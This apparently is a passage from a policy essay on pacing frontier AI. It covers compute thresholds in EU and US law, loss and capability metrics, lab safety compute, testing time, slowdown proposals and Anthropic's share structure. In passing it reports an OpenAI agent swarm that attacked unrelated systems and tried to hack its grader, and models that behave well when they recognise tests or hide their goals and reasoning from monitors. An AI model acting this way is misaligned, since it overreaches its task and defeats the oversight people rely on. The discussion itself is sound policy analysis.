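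Knowing what a rival has can calm a race as well as speed it up. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had a few dozen launchers at most. A reliable count of the chips a rival is running might ease fears in the same way.

Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Americans remain anxious about China even though evaluations repeatedly show Chinese models trailing American ones. She writes that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Counting operating chips would help with the first mistake, because it separates chips that exist from chips that have only been announced, but it could encourage people to mistake resources for capabilities. When Qian asked people in Washington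 how large a lead would be large enough, nobody had a clear answer, and measuring compute can't provide one.

Visibility matters most for agreements between labs, because labs that promise to limit themselves must be able to check on each other. A new data centre is hard to hide, but what happens inside is much easier to conceal. An outsider can see that Anthropic is running a site without knowing how much of the site's compute goes to research. The most visible figures could therefore support an agreement about how much a lab builds, but not one about what it does with the chips.

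### Thresholds in law

Governments already use one measure of compute, the number of operations that went into training a model, to decide which models need special rules.

| Law | Threshold | Further conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | none, and the European Commission can add models below the line | test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
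| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26 | the fullest duties require annual revenue above $500m | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | annual revenue above $500m | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. The European total includes operations used to generate synthetic training data. California adds the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that used for the original training run.

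In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended using compute thresholds to decide which models are worth testing. It argued that nobody proposed to ban models for being large, since any restrictions would depend on the test results. Without such a filter, every start-up would have to pay to test models that could not plausibly be dangerous. Regulators could filter by the number of users or by demonstrated harm instead, but they would learn those only after release, whereas a lab knows roughly, before a training run starts, how many operations it will take.

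The argument depended on the observation, sound at the time, that the most capable language models were those trained with the most compute. Anthropic has since published figures that undermine it.

### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Outsiders' estimates had generally been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, because better algorithms have contributed more than extra training compute. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic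 data and reinforcement learning.

These numbers come from Anthropic alone, and they aren't evidence that other labs' models take as little compute to train. But Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them. Rivals can now see how efficient its training is, and Anthropic used the disclosure to argue for rules that would cover more of its own models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, acknowledged a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

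Several of the year's strongest models therefore fell below the threshold set by California and New York. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 still counts as a frontier developer, but the duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover its smaller models. McCandlish says that because of this gap, the rules didn't cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

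Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That would help for a while. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, and the lower threshold will have the same problem. Legislators would have to keep cutting the figure, and each cut would cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

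David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and so help well-funded labs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times the proposed limit. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure implied that his estimate was more than ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. Sacks' worry about small companies is reasonable for a rule based on compute alone, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that covers only large developers. A revenue condition like California's would spare most start-ups.

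The episode also shows how little outsiders can establish about training compute. Specialists had spent years estimating it, and their estimates for one of the world's most closely watched labs were still typically too high. A regulator that relies on this number has to get it from the lab. The April memo reflected labs' incentive to make investors think they have as much compute as possible, but if using 10^26 operations to train a model brings paperwork, labs will want regulators to think each model took less.

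### What to measure instead

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed pretraining loss as the basis for common limits two weeks before Kaplan's post. Such a limit would hold until the industry reached an agreed milestone in monitoring its models. Loss reflects the effect of better algorithms, which compute does not measure, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought it much better than compute alone for that reason. Pachocki concedes that labs use different test data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test data, while OpenAI's far stronger GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 on OpenAI's own code.

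Kaplan objects mainly that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's published losses with a capability score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. The score is an internal version of the index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
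| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much stronger o3. The relationship also changes over time. 机器之心 reports that METR found the capability index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in OpenAI's loss did.

Goodhart's law applies to loss as well. A lab that wanted to stay within a limit based on loss could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective. Either change would make the measured loss look worse without weakening the finished model. The lab would lose almost nothing by doing this, because no customer pays for low loss. A capability score is harder to lower, because the lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

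Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push labs to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Among four recent Claude models, automated audits found less misaligned behaviour in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak support for his concern, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved well for the auditors. OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that stronger pretraining lets a model reason without writing its reasoning where a monitor can read it.

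Capability scores have weaknesses too. A lab gets them only after it has trained the model, and good tests are running out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Public scores also arrive late. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 and the best Claude on sale scored 179.4, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed the internal model.

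According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up research. That seems better than any single number, since a lab would find it hard to manipulate all of these measures in the same direction. A compute threshold can still help decide which developers to look at. Amodei proposed this use in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for outside testers to examine every model above a threshold for four kinds of serious risk. The law would need another way to cover capable models below the threshold, as EU law already has.

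Outsiders would learn more from a lab's compute if the lab disclosed how it was used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check such figures. A lab would log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and purpose, and auditors would compare the log with what the machines were doing. In the paper's example, a lab that agreed to slow down would reduce the share of its compute spent on new capabilities research from 66% to 20%. It could keep all its chips and power capacity, so the scores in OpenAI's memo would not change.

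The difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research, because a lab under a limit would relabel whatever it could. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that advances capabilities. They note that counting everything a lab does would be simplest but would give the lab no reason to move compute into safety research. Dean and Larsen think a basic version of their log would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if labs tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to distinguish 66% from 20%, but not to resolve differences of a few percentage points.

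## Whether the need for capital weakens safety and the ability to slow down

The need for capital could make AI less safe in four ways. A lab might give its safety researchers too few chips, shorten its tests to release a model sooner, chase growth to cover its fixed costs, or refuse to slow down unless its rivals do too. Competition could lead to all four even if no lab needed investors. Google, for example, paid for its chips from its own cash for years, but it also has rivals. Evidence that a lab was careless therefore does not prove that the need for capital was the cause.

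### Safety's share of compute

Anthropic found that about 6% of the research compute it used in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, Infobae reports. This work includes alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation. Within the research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when compute helped safety and capabilities equally, it counted that compute as capabilities work.

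A lab can devote a small share of its chips to safety without neglecting it, since testing a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The share also depends on what else the lab is doing. Suppose safety researchers use 60 of a lab's 1,000 research chips. If the lab adds another 1,000 for a training run, safety's share falls from 6% to 3%, even though the researchers still have 60 chips.

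The amount of compute Anthropic uses for safety has probably grown a great deal. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of this went to safety, that was about $360 million in six months, compared with the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. This estimate is rough because the 6% comes from one week in July, which may not be typical, and because some internal use isn't research.

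Lack of money can't explain why the share was so low. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called safety "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). But it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It was shorter of chips than of money, and it chose to use most of its research chips for capabilities.

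In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

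The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute secured by mid-2023. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts available at the end of that year. A fifth of that would have been about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had two years later.

OpenAI's record is better evidence of neglect than Anthropic's 6%, because the person running OpenAI's safety research said that the work lacked chips. But OpenAI wasn't short of capital in the ordinary sense, since it had recently received billions of dollars from Microsoft. Its safety researchers had to compete for scarce chips with ChatGPT's customers and with colleagues building the next model.

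### Testing time

Labs have a strong reason to release models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If that share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, those models earned about $4.5 billion a month. Delaying a new model by a month would cost much less, since most customers would keep using the old one, but some would leave for a rival. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier.

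The best-known cases of shortened testing come from OpenAI. People who tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 had about six months. In May 2024 OpenAI ran its safety tests of GPT-4o in roughly a week, according to employees who spoke to The Washington Post. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing o3 had less than a week, and linked the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. That may be true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

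OpenAI also delayed work for safety reasons in 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that in late September it stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion that autumn, so needing money doesn't always make a lab rush. Another public failure might have frightened investors more than a late model did.

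Longer testing may also reveal less than it used to. Anthropic told investors that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, another month of the same tests won't reveal much. Testers then need better methods or access to the training process, as well as more time.

### The cost of standing still

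Anthropic must pay most of its roughly $900 billion in commitments even if its models improve slowly, so it would want to keep its chips in use during a slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses an agreed danger threshold, labs should have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers or to safety. This shift would cost Anthropic little at first, as long as demand exceeds what it can supply.

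The difficulty comes later, because AI models lose their value quickly. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, an average of about 15% a month. If a lab released nothing new for six months and its prices fell that fast, it would earn about 60% less for the same work. Prices for the best models fall more slowly. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by only 20% in September, two months after OpenAI's fivefold price cut.

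A lab with large fixed costs needs new models to protect its revenue, especially if customers can leave easily. Dagens PS reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts.

Fixed compute costs are the clearest way that funding makes it harder for labs to slow down. But an older model's price falls partly because rivals release better ones, so if every lab slowed down together, each would lose much less than a lab that slowed down alone.

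### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic had been asking for a joint slowdown for some time. In June 2026 it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to The Decoder. It added that the other leading labs would have to slow down too, with a credible way to check that they had, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

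Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

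His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Let outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed to this alone |
| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | labs in democratic countries, with government support |
| Seek a wider agreement and ways to verify it | the United States, other democracies and authoritarian governments |

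Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He says a coordinated slowdown would let labs do this work without giving up their commercial advantage.

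Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output, and a private pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay new models could look like a cartel. Safety concerns may not excuse such a pact. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Labs can share safety research with much less legal risk. Congress could also avoid most of the problem by imposing a limit on all labs, because they would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal.

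On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

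The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends that the law require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals overstate the delay, because older models can keep doing research while the newest one waits.

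The training delay is a larger concession than the 14-day rule, and Anthropic says the delay let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), drawing on the prospectus, describes what may be the same delay, which Anthropic made to protect a new model from theft. A stolen model could be dangerous, but theft would also hurt Anthropic's business, so the delay is weaker evidence that the company is willing to put safety before profit.

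### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt them. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the document that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, beyond letting evaluators in. He also calls recursive self-improvement its core business plan, because Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. The later 14-day wait and training delay weaken his first conclusion but don't overturn it.

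Anthropic's two messages are compatible but in tension. Amodei wants a limit that binds everyone, and the prospectus describes how the company will compete until one exists. Anthropic is therefore pursuing the process that Amodei considers most dangerous while asking for rules to restrain it. In the same autumn, METR found that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

Anthropic also told investors how self-improvement could go wrong. Models could pass on their flaws to their successors in ways that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The company said its ability to measure alignment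 might decline as models become better at hiding their goals. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

A company has to describe serious risks before it sells shares to the public, and supporters of stock market listings can cite these warnings as a benefit. Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages for them, compared with 38 of more than 250 at SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But a long list of risks also protects a company if shareholders sue after a loss. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Wang and Soni found no figure in the draft for its spending on safety research.

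Outside evaluators can learn more than investors do. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, partly to protect commercially sensitive information. A company with no shareholders would also have secrets to protect from rivals, so the redactions, too, result as much from competition as from the need for capital.

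### Support, criticism and the "race to the top"

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay and said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang thought companies would pace themselves, while Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. That month, President Trump called the fears a hoax and rejected new rules, although the White House later backed steps similar to embedded evaluators.

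A lab gives up very little by agreeing in principle to slow down if everyone else does. AI workers say in a statement, which Clark reprints in full, that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic used to promise that it would slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in the third version of its responsible scaling policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models.

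Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, includes that change in a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objects to Anthropic's compute contracts, to its use of Claude to speed up research, and to a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility in its policy and that the contracts were ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

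The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. Dagens PS reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the warnings about AI might be marketing before the stock market listings.

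Amodei defends building frontier models by arguing that when a leading lab adopts a good safety practice, its rivals will copy it to attract staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that a leading lab also speeds up the whole field, but he thinks the benefit is larger, and that it is greatest when the lab is ahead.

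OpenAI admitted evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is a good example of the race to the top working. But Mowshowitz says neither lab has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety, and he thinks even the best current safety practice is far from good enough. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works to some extent from second place, so a lab can use it to defend fighting for first place only if the extra influence justifies the extra speed.

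Competition can also discourage good safety practice. Amodei writes that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block many harmless questions from biologists, and that competitors advertise their looser rules. Anthropic told investors that the market would reward safe AI. That is likely when a safe model is also more reliable, because the customer benefits. The market is less likely to reward precautions against a pandemic, because most of the people they protect aren't customers.

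### Who can overrule the shareholders

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after the disagreements over its direction that followed. Some people at OpenAI feared "industrial capture", according to Contrary Research. Anthropic needed far more than $1 billion, so its founders tried to keep investors from controlling it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives them a legal defence if they delay a profitable model, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so people its AI might harm can't.

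The division of votes protects the directors more firmly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of share.

| Holder | Class | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| the seven founders' company | F | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| public shareholders | A | one vote per share, at most 49.9% in total |
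| mainly business partners | N | none, except where the law requires it |
| employees other than the founders | E | certain limited matters only |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their special shares pay nothing. So public shareholders can't dismiss Amodei for slowing down, even if they all vote together. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing.

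The founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, according to Mowshowitz, who regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's separate safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither man's career has been in AI safety. When most of the founders have gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow a hostile takeover.

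Voting control can't protect a lab from everyone who can withhold money. Investors can refuse to buy new shares, customers can leave, and employees who hold shares lose money when the price falls. The Trust also can't use its votes to remove the clause that makes it more expensive for Anthropic to borrow from Broadcom if revenue falls short. Founder control doesn't guarantee caution either, as Zuckerberg has used his votes at Meta to spend more than many shareholders wanted.

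OpenAI has a different structure, with a nonprofit above the business. When it reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation too. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release. PitchBook (2026) considers Anthropic's single company simpler than OpenAI's several entities.

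OpenAI's history shows how weak formal control can be. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, its investors and Microsoft's computers. Anthropic's Trust has never been through a similar conflict.

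### Whether a rich lab can afford to wait

Capital can also make a lab safer. It pays for researchers and security staff, whose work can reduce the resources that precautions require. According to Askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, Anthropic reported that a newer system for blocking dangerous requests needed only about 1% more computing, and that testers found no universal way around it in more than 1,700 hours. A lab with large reserves can also survive a few months of lost sales, while one about to run out of cash may have to release whatever it has.

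Anthropic's Mythos models are the best test of this argument. Anthropic had the first of them in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software weaknesses and could repair them before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said at the time that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a broad release. Amodei later wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been much more rational economically, and that the delay probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months.

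Anthropic could clearly afford to delay Mythos, since its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May. But the delay probably cost less than Amodei suggests. Anthropic was already rationing its existing models that spring because it was short of chips, so it would have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone. It also had a lead it could give up, and the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts that a leader will use its lead for safety.

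In the autumn, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been a success, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic explained that the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. That position is consistent, and the release alone doesn't show that Anthropic took an unjustified risk. Still, Anthropic didn't wait, even though it had well over $100 billion in reserve.

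In November, after raising about $118 billion more, Anthropic announced the training delay. The Straits Times reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't panic. Anthropic had plenty of money throughout these months, so money can't easily explain why it held back Mythos but released Opus 5.5. More likely reasons are its position relative to OpenAI and its judgement that Mythos was more dangerous.
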